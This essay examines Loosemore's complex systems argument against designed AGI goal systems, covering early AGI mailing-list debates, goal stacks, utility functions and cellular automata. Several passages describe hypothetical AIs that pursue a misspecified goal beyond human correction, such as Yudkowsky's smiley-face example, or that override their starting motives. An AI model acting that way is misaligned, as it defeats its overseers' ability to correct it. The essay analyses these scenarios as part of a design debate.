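# The complex systems problem as an argument against designed goal architectures in AGI

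## Loosemore, the early AGI community and the question of goals

The complex systems problem is an argument about how people can and cannot build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and act across the range of tasks that humans can handle. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, made this argument on internet mailing lists from 2005 and in a 2007 paper. He held that a mind is probably a complex system, one with many interacting, adapting parts whose joint behaviour shows regularities that nobody can derive from the rules of the parts. If he is right, an engineer cannot start from the desired intelligent behaviour and work back to the mechanisms that would produce it.

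Loosemore also strongly distrusted designs with explicitly stated goals, and he wanted such a machine's motivation to come from a large number of weak influences acting together. The first view does not obviously support the second.

### A small field and its mailing lists

The founders of AI research wanted to build a thinking machine, but by the 1970s and 1980s most of their successors had turned to narrower problems, partly because the original one had proved so hard. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online history of the field that he still revises, Wang (2007) dates the return of the original goal to roughly 2004 to 2007. In 2001, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin had already begun compiling a book also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out in 2006. That year, about 40 researchers met for the first AGI workshop. Wang recalls that they agreed intelligence deserved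 study as a whole, but not on what AGI was or how to reach it. A conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

The workshop took place in Washington DC on 20 and 21 May 2006, under the name of Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute. The speakers' contributions became a book, Goertzel and Wang (2007), *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, which some catalogues date 2006 but Loosemore cites as 2007. In the opening chapter, Wang and Goertzel (2006), *Introduction: Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors defended the field against eight standing objections, including that AGI is impossible, hype or dangerous. Loosemore's 2007 paper is a chapter of this book, so its first readers were people who already wanted to build an AGI and needed advice on how.

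Much of the arguing took place by email. The SL4 list opened on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the central figure in both. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level of a scale that ranks ideas about future technology by how startling they are. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by an early member, describes SL4 as a breakaway from the older Extropians list, with AGI as its biggest topic. There was also a list devoted to AGI. The lists shared subscribers, and arguments spread between them. In June 2006, for example, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard sent a reply to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006), *Re: Two draft papers*, to SL4, the AGI list, the Extropians' successor list and a transhumanist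 discussion list.

Loosemore wrote to several of these lists. In an August 2005 post, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, he appealed to his standing as a cognitive scientist to defend his view of how an artificial mind would have to be built. By 2014 he was in mathematical and physical sciences at Wells College in Aurora, New York. His publications include a chapter with T. A. Harley on what brain-localisation data can do for cognitive psychology (2010) and one with Goertzel called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" (2012). He therefore took seriously both AGI and the prospect of machines rapidly overtaking people. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), he counted himself among "only a handful of people on this planet" able to build a strong AI, and said he was working on it in between teaching and fundraising. He reported no finished system in the texts discussed here,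 so readers can judge only his proposals.

### Two ways of giving a machine goals

A machine that acts needs a way to choose its next action. The older of the two usual answers goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver, written around 1960, used means-ends analysis. The program compared the present state with the desired one and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If a condition for that action was missing, meeting the condition became a new goal, which the program handled in the same way.

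An architecture with a goal stack holds explicit goal statements and breaks them into subgoals, working on the most recent one first. Someone sending a parcel might do the same. The post office won't accept the parcel unwrapped, and wrapping it requires tape from upstairs. The person now has three goals, with fetching the tape at the top, wrapping the parcel below it, and sending the parcel at the bottom. They complete the top goal, remove it, and return to the one below. This design appeals to engineers because anyone can read the machine's current aim and, beneath it, the reason for that aim. The same structure is also a weakness, because every subgoal inherits any flaw in the statement at the bottom.

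The other answer comes from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. If $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, the agent looks for the action that maximises

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

Suppose a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. On a dry day, the walk is worth 8 to her with the umbrella and 10 without it, because her hands are free. In rain, it is worth 6 with the umbrella and 0 without it. If the chance of rain is 30%, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it at home has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so she takes it. At a 20% chance, the figures are 7.6 and 8.0, so she leaves it at home. The two options are equal at 25%. Her choice follows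 from how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks rain is, without any statement such as "stay dry".

Some theorists regard the second scheme as the general form of the first. Wang's history quotes a claim from work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, that most or all known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function. AIXI is uncomputable, so it defines an ideal and cannot be run.

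The machine that Loosemore (2014) attacks in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* has a "motivation and goal management" module that both splits goal statements into subgoals and applies an expected utility function to states of the world. He presents it as an extrapolation from Newell and Simon. Yudkowsky would have objected to combining the two schemes. In an exchange that Loosemore (2005) reproduced in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Yudkowsky had insisted that what mainstream AI researchers know about goal hierarchies is quite different from what decision theorists know about expected utility, with some overlap. Loosemore replied that he was lumping the two groups together because most AI people he knew were familiar with decision theory. That does not really answer the point, because a complaint about brittle goal statements may not apply to a utility function, which need not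 contain any statements.

### Why the Friendly AI programme wanted goals it could check

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's programme for building an AI whose goal system is reliably benevolent and stays so as the AI improves itself. He set it out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures* (2001). Yudkowsky expected the usual engineering practice of finding faults by testing and then repairing them to fail for a machine that outgrows its makers. Loosemore quotes his example, in which programmers train a network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones and build an AI that values whatever the network classes as a smile. The AI works well during development, but later it commands technology powerful enough to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which the network also classes as smiles, and by then nobody can correct it. If testing cannot expose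 such a fault in time, the goal system has to be checked before anyone switches the machine on. That requires a goal system specified well enough for people to work out what it implies, and some property of it that survives every round of self-modification. Yudkowsky told Loosemore that he had given up blind exploration for this reason, and that from then on "I understand exactly what I'm doing *before* I do it."

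Michael Wilson was among those on SL4 who defended the same demand. In Wilson (2005), *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, he presented the requirement for "strong predictability" as his own position and, to a lesser extent, the Institute's. A month later, in Wilson (2005), *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, he wrote that looking for a stable and friendly motivational system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. Goertzel, who was unpersuaded, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had never seen the reasoning laid out as a clear logical argument, so he assembled one himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture will probably improve itself very fast, and the result will probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that do not fit with complex and fragile human values. Goertzel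 is a critic of the argument and calls his reconstruction heuristic, but it does explain why the people Loosemore was arguing with would not accept "probably fine".

### Loosemore's texts in order

Loosemore's writings on the subject span nine years. Some concern method (how researchers should build or study a mind), and others concern motivation (what makes the finished mind want one thing rather than another).

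- 17 August 2005, SL4, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*. Motivation. Loosemore places a motivational system underneath the intelligence and asks what an AI would do once it could edit its own motives.
- 7 September 2005, SL4, *The Relevance of Complex Systems*. Method, with a corollary for Yudkowsky: if working AGIs are complex systems, nobody can absolutely guarantee a Friendly one.
- October 2005, SL4, a proposal that survives in Wilson's reply. Mostly method: build software for trying out large numbers of cognitive designs. At the end Loosemore turns to motivation and asks for a "motivational/emotional system" distinct from the goal stack.
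- 26 August 2006, SL4, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). Method. The second part reissues the September critique, with a postscript in which he allows that a full AGI on Yudkowsky's lines might turn out not to be complex after all.
- 2007, "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology", his chapter in the workshop volume. Method: since nobody can derive the behaviour of a mind from its mechanisms, AI should become an experimental science.
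- About 2007 and 2008, posts to the AGI list. Method. He now calls the argument the "complex systems problem" and tries, with examples, to clear up what he sees as constant confusion about it.
- 2 February 2011, Extropy-chat, *Safety of human-like motivation systems*. Motivation: Loosemore describes a diffuse system in which very many constraints hold the machine's motives in place.
- 2013, Loosemore (2013), *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*. Method, applied to cognitive science: researchers who perfect separate local models of the mind will never arrive at a unified theory. Loosemore himself dates the chapter 2011.
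- March 2014, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. Motivation: he attacks predictions that an AGI will pursue a badly stated goal to disaster, and sketches his alternative design.

The list posts are quick, often angry replies to particular opponents, and it would be unfair to hold Loosemore to every phrase in them. His position also changed. In August 2005 he thought that an AI's eventual motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with", because self-knowledge would let it override them. In February 2011 he argued that an AI that began with empathy for humans would keep it through every redesign. Combining all nine entries into one theory will therefore attribute to him a view that he did not hold at any single time.

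Loosemore's writings on complexity and his writings on goals have little connection, which makes it harder to use complexity as an argument against designed goals. The 2014 paper contains his fullest published case against goal statements and utility functions, but it neither cites the 2007 chapter nor mentions complex systems. His main objection there is that it is incoherent for the machines in the disaster stories to know that their reasoning can go wrong and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. His clearest link between complexity and goals is the corollary of September 2005, which is a claim about guarantees. In the same passage he adds that other indications of Friendliness are "a different matter".

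Someone who accepts the claim about complexity could conclude only that no proof of good behaviour is available, and still design an AGI's goals with that in mind. A stronger conclusion is that written goals would not govern a complex mind at all. Loosemore went further and preferred that designers give up explicit goals for a diffuse system because it would be safer. Each stronger conclusion needs support that the previous one does not supply. Wilson drew nearly the opposite lesson. He told Loosemore that AGIs that people can formally verify will resemble software more than organisms, and he wanted to build that kind.

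## When global behaviour cannot be derived from local rules

In the 2007 chapter, Loosemore used the term "global-local disconnect" for the lack of a way to derive a complex system's overall behaviour from its rules. The idea is easy to illustrate but hard to define precisely, because a system can be unpredictable in several ways, some of which would not matter to an engineer.

### What counts as a complex system

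Specialists have never agreed on a definition of a complex system. According to *What Makes Complex Systems Complex?* (Abbott, 2018), recent definitions mostly follow Herbert Simon's from 1962. Simon described a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that inferring the properties of the whole from the parts is "not a trivial matter", and he stated that he meant a practical difficulty.

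In a September 2005 post, Loosemore described systems made of many roughly identical elements. Each element is simple but can do some computation, exchange messages with others, take in outside influences and adapt. He wrote that most such systems evolve chaotically and some lock into one state. He reserved the capitalised word "Complex" for systems whose ordered global behaviour does not appear derivable from the elements' rules by any analytic mathematics.

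Loosemore's argument depends entirely on the third condition, the lack of a derivation, which is also the vaguest. It might mean that nobody has found a derivation yet, that any derivation would be too long to use, or that none exists. Loosemore meant the last. He appealed to the view that some mathematical problems are impossible to solve, not merely difficult, which he associated with Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof. Simon's definition requires only the weakest of the three meanings.

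Shalizi (1997), in *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")*, a notebook entry he has revised many times since, offers a condition that is easier to check. A complex system has many strongly interacting parts and no effective description in terms of a few variables. If somebody finds such a description, the system wasn't complex. This definition doesn't depend on the "edge of chaos", a phrase Loosemore used for his orderly systems and which Shalizi counts among the field's ideas that did not pan out.

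A system can be complicated and still have global behaviour that can be derived from its parts. An airliner has an enormous number of parts, but its designers can separate their effects and calculate what the whole will do, because they designed each part to do much the same thing whatever the others are doing.

The confusion that annoyed Loosemore most was between complex systems and chaotic ones. Yudkowsky had challenged him to name one useful piece of technical understanding that came from chaos theory. Loosemore answered that chaos theory "has no relevance to AI" and that he now had no idea what Yudkowsky had thought he was talking about. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) explains that in a chaotic system, starting points that lie very close together lead to states that are far apart, so long-range prediction would require infinitely precise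 measurement. One example is the process of doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part, and repeating. An initial error of one part in a billion doubles each time and swamps the answer after about 30 steps. Yet the formula $x_n = 2^n x_0 \bmod 1$ gives the result of any step, so someone who knew the starting number exactly could calculate the millionth without working through the earlier ones. In the systems Loosemore had in mind, even exact knowledge of the start does not make such a shortcut possible.

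An undecidable problem is a family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. This is difficult because the question sets no time limit. What a program will have done after a thousand steps is decidable, since one can run it for a thousand steps. Wolfram (1985) points out in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that the fate of a system with a fixed, finite number of cells is also decidable, because the system must eventually repeat a state. With 100 two-state cells, this happens within $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. Every machine that anyone builds is finite, so an engineer will face calculations that are too long rather than questions that are strictly undecidable.

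In mathematics, a string of digits is random if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string itself. Most strings are random, and Zwirn and Delahaye give a counting argument that fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by even ten binary digits. The history of a complex system is not random in this sense, however messy it looks, because a short rule and a starting state reproduce all of it. But it is hard to compute the history quickly from that rule and starting state.

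### A glider in Conway's Life

Loosemore's example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all change together at each step according to the states of their neighbours. In Life, a cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. The only rules are that a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours.

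Five live cells in the right arrangement make a glider. Here it goes through its four-step cycle, with live cells shown as #:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have one live neighbour, so both die. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours, so they survive. The dead cells at the left of the second row and under the middle of the bottom row each have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. The dead cell in the centre has five and stays dead. This leaves five live cells in a different shape. By step 4, the original shape has returned one cell lower and one cell to the right.

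Neither rule involves movement, but we can still prove from them that the glider moves. The shape at step 2 is the starting shape flipped across its diagonal and shifted down one row. Life's rules are the same in every direction, so two more steps must flip and shift the shape again, and the two flips cancel, leaving a diagonal move. This is a valid derivation of global behaviour from local rules, but only someone who already has the glider can carry it out, and nothing in the rules indicates that this arrangement of five cells is worth looking at.

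Other patterns are much harder to foresee. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) shows a starting pattern that turns into a clown's face at step 110, and a "glider gun" that produces a new glider every 30 steps. It also describes Langton's ant, a marker that moves over a grid, turning right on black squares and left on white ones and changing the colour of each square as it leaves. The ant wanders without apparent order for about 10,000 steps, then begins repeating a 104-step pattern that moves it away in a straight line indefinitely. People learned this by running the system, and nobody has found a way to predict it from the turning rules.

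The Game of Life falls short of Loosemore's own definition of a complex system in one respect, because its cells follow a fixed rule and do not adapt. He called it one of the most trivial systems one could think about, and reasoned that if derivation fails even there, it has little chance with far more tangled systems.

### Running a rule and finding a rule

Anyone can find out what Conway's Game of Life will do from a given start by running it. A designer has the opposite problem of knowing which patterns she wants and needing a rule that will produce them. In Life, the question is whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted to see and then found the rule that generates them. In an October 2007 post to the AGI list, Loosemore (2007) insisted that his paper was about this inverse question, and that it was the only issue he wanted to defend.

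Loosemore contrasted this with the case of Newton, who also worked back from observed behaviour to a rule. The planets moved in ellipses, Newton and several others suspected an inverse-square law of gravitation, and Newton proved that such a law gives ellipses. Loosemore thought the guess and the proof both depended on a compact relation between the law and the orbits. If the orbits had instead had some bizarre shape that resulted from interactions among five million kinds of particle, and that only a full simulation could reveal, Newton would never have had a hypothesis to test.

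In 2005 Loosemore had made a stronger claim, that no function takes the rules of Life and returns descriptions of all its regular forms, glider guns included. Taken literally, this is wrong. A program can work through every finite starting pattern, running each for longer and longer, and print those that return to their original shape. Abbott (2006), in *Emergence Explained*, accordingly classes the basic patterns of Life as recursively enumerable, which means that a program can list them one after another without ever finishing. Someone on the AGI list objected similarly that simulating and searching is a way of explaining the patterns. Loosemore replied that this kind of explanation would have been useless to Conway as a designer. I think that is a fair reply, but it changes the claim. His argument now requires that no *compact* relation connects rules and patterns, and neither he nor anyone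 he cites has proved this for Life.

Without such a relation a designer has to try rules out, and the number of rules depends heavily on what she allows to vary. Suppose a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its neighbours are live. Two states and nine possible counts, from 0 to 8, make 18 cases. Each case can lead to a live or a dead cell, so there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ rules, of which Life is one. If it also matters *which* neighbours are live, the nine cells of the neighbourhood have $2^9 = 512$ arrangements, and the number of rules rises to $2^{512}$, about $10^{154}$. A machine that checked a million rules a second would finish the smaller family in under a third of a second. A machine that checked a billion billion a second would need about $10^{136}$ seconds for the larger, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Checking even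 one rule is not quick, because the designer must decide which starting patterns to try and how long to watch them.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a huge set of possibilities is an obstacle only when it has no structure that a designer can use. There are also $2^{512}$ whole numbers with up to 512 binary digits, but a single subtraction finds the one that must be added to another number to reach a given total. Whether rules have such structure is the point in dispute.

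Some evidence supports Loosemore on this point. Wolfram discusses the more modest inverse problem of deciding whether a given patch of cells can arise after one step of a two-dimensional automaton. In general, this problem is NP-complete. A proposed earlier state is quick to check, but every known method that always finds one if it exists needs an exponentially long search in the worst case. The rule is already known in this problem, so we should not expect it to be easier to find the rule as well.

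People have, however, successfully worked backwards from a global behaviour to local rules. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes an automaton by Albert and Culik, with 14 states per cell, that can emulate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik constructed its rule to have this ability, and the construction leaves part of the rule table free, so any of a set of rules would have worked. This is different from finding rules that produce a particular collection of gliders and guns, but it shows that global behaviour can sometimes guide the choice of local rules.

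### Computational irreducibility

The usual name for the difficulty of the forward question, computational irreducibility, comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much computation as running it. Much of theoretical physics consists of shortcuts, such as calculating where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day. Wolfram argued that a shortcut is possible only if the predictor's computations are more sophisticated than the system's, and that no predictor has this advantage over a system that is itself a general-purpose computer. He later distinguished irreducibility from chaos in *A New Kind of Science*, since even a predictor with the rules and the complete initial conditions must still do all the computation.

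Life has been proved universal, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can make it carry out any computation. So has rule 110, one of the 256 "elementary" automata, in which the cells form a single row and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. (Three two-state cells have eight arrangements, hence $2^8$ rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.) Universality makes some long-run questions undecidable. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every Life pattern, whether it will die out.

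Zwirn and Delahaye prove that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about $\log^2 n$, where $n$ measures the size of the input. A universal machine can simulate any other machine with only a logarithmic slowdown. If a much faster substitute existed, it would speed up every computation the universal machine simulates, including some that mathematicians have proved cannot be done much faster.

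These results concern the general case, and particular runs may be easy to predict. A lone glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so dividing a million by four shows that after a million steps it will be 250,000 cells down and 250,000 across. Proving that a system is universal shows that no shortcut works for *all* its starting states, but not whether one works for the states an engineer plans to use.

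The definition is too easy to refute if "no other way" means passing through exactly the same states as the system, because a program could pass through trivially altered versions of those states and correct the last one. Zwirn and Delahaye repair this by requiring that every method of computing step $n$ pass through close approximations of all the earlier steps, where "close" means that a short computation recovers the true value. They can then prove that no method is faster than the fastest machine that produces the steps in order. But Zwirn says there is still no proof that the familiar examples, rule 110 and Langton's ant, meet this standard. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call rule 110 the only elementary automaton with proven irreducibility. The two statements are compatible because Israeli and Goldenfeld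 count the universality of rule 110 as proof that it is irreducible.

Broader claims about irreducibility are conjecture. In 1985 Wolfram wrote only that he expected most chaotic systems to be irreducible. He later extended the claim to practically every system whose behaviour is not obviously repetitive or nested. This follows from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which states that almost any system that isn't obviously simple performs computations of equal sophistication. Wolfram is increasingly certain of the principle but allows that some aspect of it could turn out to be invalid. Nobody has proved it, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a theorem about brains or anything else.

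Even if Wolfram is right, Loosemore's inverse claim does not follow. Wolfram says that people can find the rules underlying complex behaviour, and he suspects that these rules are often extremely simple, but he thinks it is hard to deduce their consequences. Loosemore must also assume that if nobody can deduce what a set of rules will do, nobody can choose rules to produce a desired behaviour. His Newton example makes this plausible where guess and test both rely on the same compact theory, but Albert and Culik's automaton shows that it isn't true in general.

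### Predictable in bulk

An office contains at least $10^{25}$ air molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010) the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. School physics is still enough to calculate the pressure on the walls. For an ideal gas it is $p = NkT/V$, where $N$ is the number of molecules, $T$ the absolute temperature, $V$ the volume and $k$ a constant. Doubling the absolute temperature of a sealed room doubles the pressure, whatever any particular molecule does.

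Loosemore can accept this without changing much of his argument. Physicists can derive the gas law from molecular motion because the molecules' individual peculiarities average out. A gas therefore fails his third condition, and Shalizi's too, since a few variables describe it very well. But the example does mean that he cannot infer a disconnect just because a system has a vast number of interacting parts whose individual behaviour is unpredictable.

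Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether the same could happen in systems that nobody would call simple. Their method, which they call coarse-graining, starts by cutting an automaton's row of cells into blocks of $N$ cells. A projection $P$ then replaces each block with a single new cell, discarding detail. They look for a second automaton, $B$, that correctly tracks the new cells. If $f_A$ is one step of the original automaton and $f_B$ one step of the coarse one, then every starting state $a$ must satisfy

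$$P\big(f_A^{\,N}(a)\big) = f_B\big(P(a)\big).$$

Running the original for $N$ steps and then blurring must give exactly the same result as blurring first and then running $B$ for one step.

Rule 146 looks random when it runs. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and made each coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black on the previous step. Black regions therefore lose one coarse cell from each end at every coarse step. If ten coarse cells in a row are black, with white on either side, they will all be white after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of the original, and this can be predicted without running rule 146. But the forecast leaves out everything smaller than an all-black triple, which includes nearly all of the apparent randomness.

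Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They found none for the other 16, including rule 30, and could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. This result is strong evidence against inferring from irreducibility that nothing useful is predictable. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity.

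The results are weaker, however, for systems proven to be universal. One coarse description of rule 110 works because rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010. The coarse cell is black for that sequence and white for everything else, so the coarse automaton goes blank after one step and stays blank. This prediction is exact, but Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that it is trivial. Their coarse version of Albert and Culik's universal automaton is more informative, since it tracks three kinds of persistent structure, but they obtained it only after choosing convenient values for the free entries in the automaton's rule table. They also present numerical evidence that almost all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale, but they could not prove it, and one part of that evidence counts trivial descriptions like the one for rule 110.

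Coarse descriptions, like rules, have to be found by search. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a test for candidate projections but no method of deriving them. For projections onto black and white with blocks of four cells there are $2^{16} - 2 = 65{,}534$ candidates, and they tried them all. With blocks of five there are more than four billion. A designer also can't blur the system however she likes, because Israeli and Goldenfeld found that each automaton allows only certain projections. An observer can choose among those to suit her interests but cannot add to them. So coarse-graining closes the disconnect for some global properties but not others, and nobody knows in advance whether it will do so for the property a designer cares about.

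### Building inside Life

Enthusiasts have designed large machines inside Life, including general-purpose computers, although the disconnect might seem to rule this out. A stream of gliders serves as a signal, with a glider in a given position standing for 1 and a gap for 0. To invert a signal, the builder aims a gun's unbroken stream across it so that colliding gliders destroy each other. The gun's gliders get through only where the signal had a gap, so the surviving stream is the inverted signal. This device and a few similar ones are enough to build any logic circuit.

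These builders left the rule alone and chose the starting pattern, so they did not answer Loosemore's question about Conway. But they too had an inverse problem to solve. They worked back from a stated global behaviour to an arrangement of cells that would produce it, and could explain why it would. The universality that makes Life's general behaviour so hard to predict also makes such a computer possible.

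Their method depends on finding reliable parts by experiment and then keeping them apart. Gliders travel through empty space and meet only where and when the builder has arranged. A single misplaced cell will often wreck the structure. The finished machine is merely complicated, though it is made from complex material, and the builders could understand it because they had removed almost all the interaction that makes Life hard to predict. This method works only for machines that can do their job with their parts kept this separate.

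## The argument that a mind cannot be designed from the top down

Loosemore did not think a mind could work with its parts kept apart in this way. A general intelligence has to learn from its surroundings, and he expected learning to tangle the parts again, however neatly a designer had separated them. He thought top-down design, which works back from the desired behaviour to the mechanisms, would not work for an AGI, just as it would not have worked for Conway.

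The abstract of the 2007 chapter gives the argument in a few sentences. Loosemore filled it out on the AGI list, on his own blog and in a long comment on someone else's. In a later forum exchange, Loosemore referred a critic to the chapter and the *Manifesto* as the places where he had made his case. The abstract and the restatements together give five steps:

1. Systems whose parts interact in certain tangled ways usually show regularities in their overall behaviour that nobody can derive from the parts.
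2. Every serious proposal for a general intelligence ends up with parts of this kind, above all once it includes learning and development.
3. So an intelligence is probably a complex system.
4. In a complex system, the mechanisms that support a behaviour need bear no visible relation to it.
5. So engineers who derive mechanisms from the behaviour they want will probably fail.

Loosemore is more cautious in the abstract than in the list posts. He calls it "arguable" that intelligent systems involve "some amount of complexity", and infers that nobody should expect an analytic relation between their global behaviour and their mechanisms. That inference is too quick, because some of a system's global properties may be derivable when others are not, as with rule 146. A mind could therefore contain some complexity while its reasoning, or its motives, remained derivable. In *The Complex Cognitive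 Systems Manifesto*, Loosemore calls human cognition "almost certainly a partial complex system", which again leaves open which part is complex.

### Four marks of a tangled system

Loosemore supported the first step with examples. *Reducing AGI complexity* (2007), a sympathetic blog post, reproduces one at length. Each computer in a large network communicates with its ten nearest neighbours and keeps a handful of numbers, U, V, W, X and Y. It updates them by a deliberately messy procedure. It picks two neighbours at random and two numbers from each, and for the next day keeps one of its own numbers equal to their average from 20 minutes earlier. If neighbours 5 and 7 show the same V, it switches to another procedure for the rest of the day.

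Waves of U values might travel across such a network, and whenever two waves met, a vortex might form and last exactly 20 minutes, although most people would expect noise. Loosemore admitted that he had made up the waves and the vortex, but he claimed that a noticeably large number of systems do something of this general kind, and that no mathematician would even try to derive the vortex from the procedure. He added that the world's biggest supercomputer would not be complex if it ran a well-behaved algorithm.

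Specialists in complex systems have made similar but milder claims. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, wrote that some of the most powerful mathematical tools are of limited help when a system's components learn as they interact. He meant particularly the methods that look for fixed points and attractors, the states to which a system returns after small disturbances, and he recommended computer models instead. But "limited help" allows for some successful derivations, and Loosemore's argument requires that there be none for the behaviour a designer cares about.

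In April 2008, Loosemore listed on his blog four properties of interacting parts that he thought were enough to put a system beyond understanding. The parts have memory if they use stored information about what they were doing earlier. They develop if they adapt or otherwise change their character over time. They have identity if the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part as well as on their types. They are nonlinear if doubling an input does not double the output. People have all four properties. Air molecules have no memory, do not develop and are interchangeable within their kind, which helps to explain why physicists can average over them.

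Loosemore challenged his readers to find any natural or engineered system that had all four properties and that anybody understood. He also wrote that no engineer had ever tried to make an artificial system of this kind conform to an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

Loosemore's list of four features does not match the usual definitions very well. According to the University of Vermont's *What are Complex Systems*, a complex system is a distributed system with many interrelated parts, no centralised control and emergent behaviour. Memory, adaptation and explicit nonlinearity are "optional extras". Under this definition, a system with all four of Loosemore's features would not be complex if a central controller ran it.

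Ed Porter, another subscriber to the AGI list, thought the claim was false. He wrote that almost all AI programs were nonlinear, and that memory, adaptation and identity were common in them. He was sure that many AI systems with all four properties had worked roughly as their designers intended, with some experimentation, though at first he could not name one. He then suggested several, including Soar and LIDA, two research programs meant as general models of cognition. His favourite example was Google's search system, which he said had remained remarkably stable even though it had adapted its indexes to an enormous amount of information for about a decade, distinguished individual users and often made nonlinear decisions.

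Internet congestion control is perhaps a clearer counterexample, because its overall behaviour can be worked out on paper. When computers share a link, each one raises its sending rate steadily until the link starts losing data, then cuts its rate in half. Each sender keeps its current rate in memory, adapts to conditions, has its own history and responds nonlinearly. Suppose two senders start at 10 and 70 units on a link that carries 100. They rise to 20 and 80, fill the link, and drop to 10 and 40. They then rise to 35 and 65 and drop to 17.5 and 32.5. Equal increases leave the gap between the senders unchanged, but each cut halves it, so it shrinks from 60 to 30 to 15 and is less than 1 after six cuts. Engineers chose the rule to produce an overall behaviour they had decided on in advance, in which senders share links fairly without overwhelming them.

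Loosemore could reasonably object that these senders develop only weakly, since their rates change but their rule does not. But that would make the features on his list a matter of degree, and the list does not specify the degree at which understanding becomes impossible.

Loosemore's reply to Porter had the same weakness. He said he had never argued that narrow AI, built for a limited range of tasks, could not work. He claimed that nobody could extend such systems into an AGI, because the effects of complexity would dominate once a system had to run on its own for a lifetime. He said researchers had hidden those effects by "mollycoddling" their systems. They ran them briefly, kept them out of general environments and did not let them ground their own symbols, or learn for themselves what those symbols refer to.

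Porter pointed out that the blog had no such restriction. He agreed that a very large, self-modifying system might become hard to control, and that getting all the parts of an AGI to work together automatically was the only really big problem apart from hardware. But Loosemore had not estimated how large a system must be, or how much of each property it must have, before design fails, so the threshold seemed to be a hunch. Months later Porter added that several people had sent him examples of well-behaved systems with all four properties. He is the only source for these messages and was openly hostile to Loosemore by then, but he was right about the original claim. The examples don't refute Loosemore's narrower claim, but only because any system that works can be called too small or too sheltered to count.

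### From tangled parts to a complex mind

The second step, that an AGI must contain such parts, is easier to defend. A machine that can handle tasks its makers did not foresee has to learn, so some of its parts must store what has happened and change in response. Loosemore observed that researchers who denied that their designs had such features usually avoided discussing how the system would develop.

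In his 2006 collection, Loosemore made this point against designers who build on Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. They might well prove that their core method was predictable, but an AGI also needs a way to form concepts and connect them with what its sensors detect, and he expected the complexity to arise there. He challenged them to show him a working system that formed increasingly abstract concepts, in areas far from its original programming, without any code liable to make it complex.

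The conclusion that a mind is probably complex does not follow from this as easily as Loosemore suggested. He wrote that a system becomes chaotic, dead or complex when people put adaptive mechanisms of this kind into it. On this argument, a working mind must be complex because it is neither chaotic nor dead. But the list omits orderly systems whose behavior can be derived, such as the two senders sharing a link. Loosemore also held that most systems of adaptive elements turn out chaotic, so having such elements does not by itself make complexity likely. He has to add that the system works, and then rule out that it works for reasons someone could derive.

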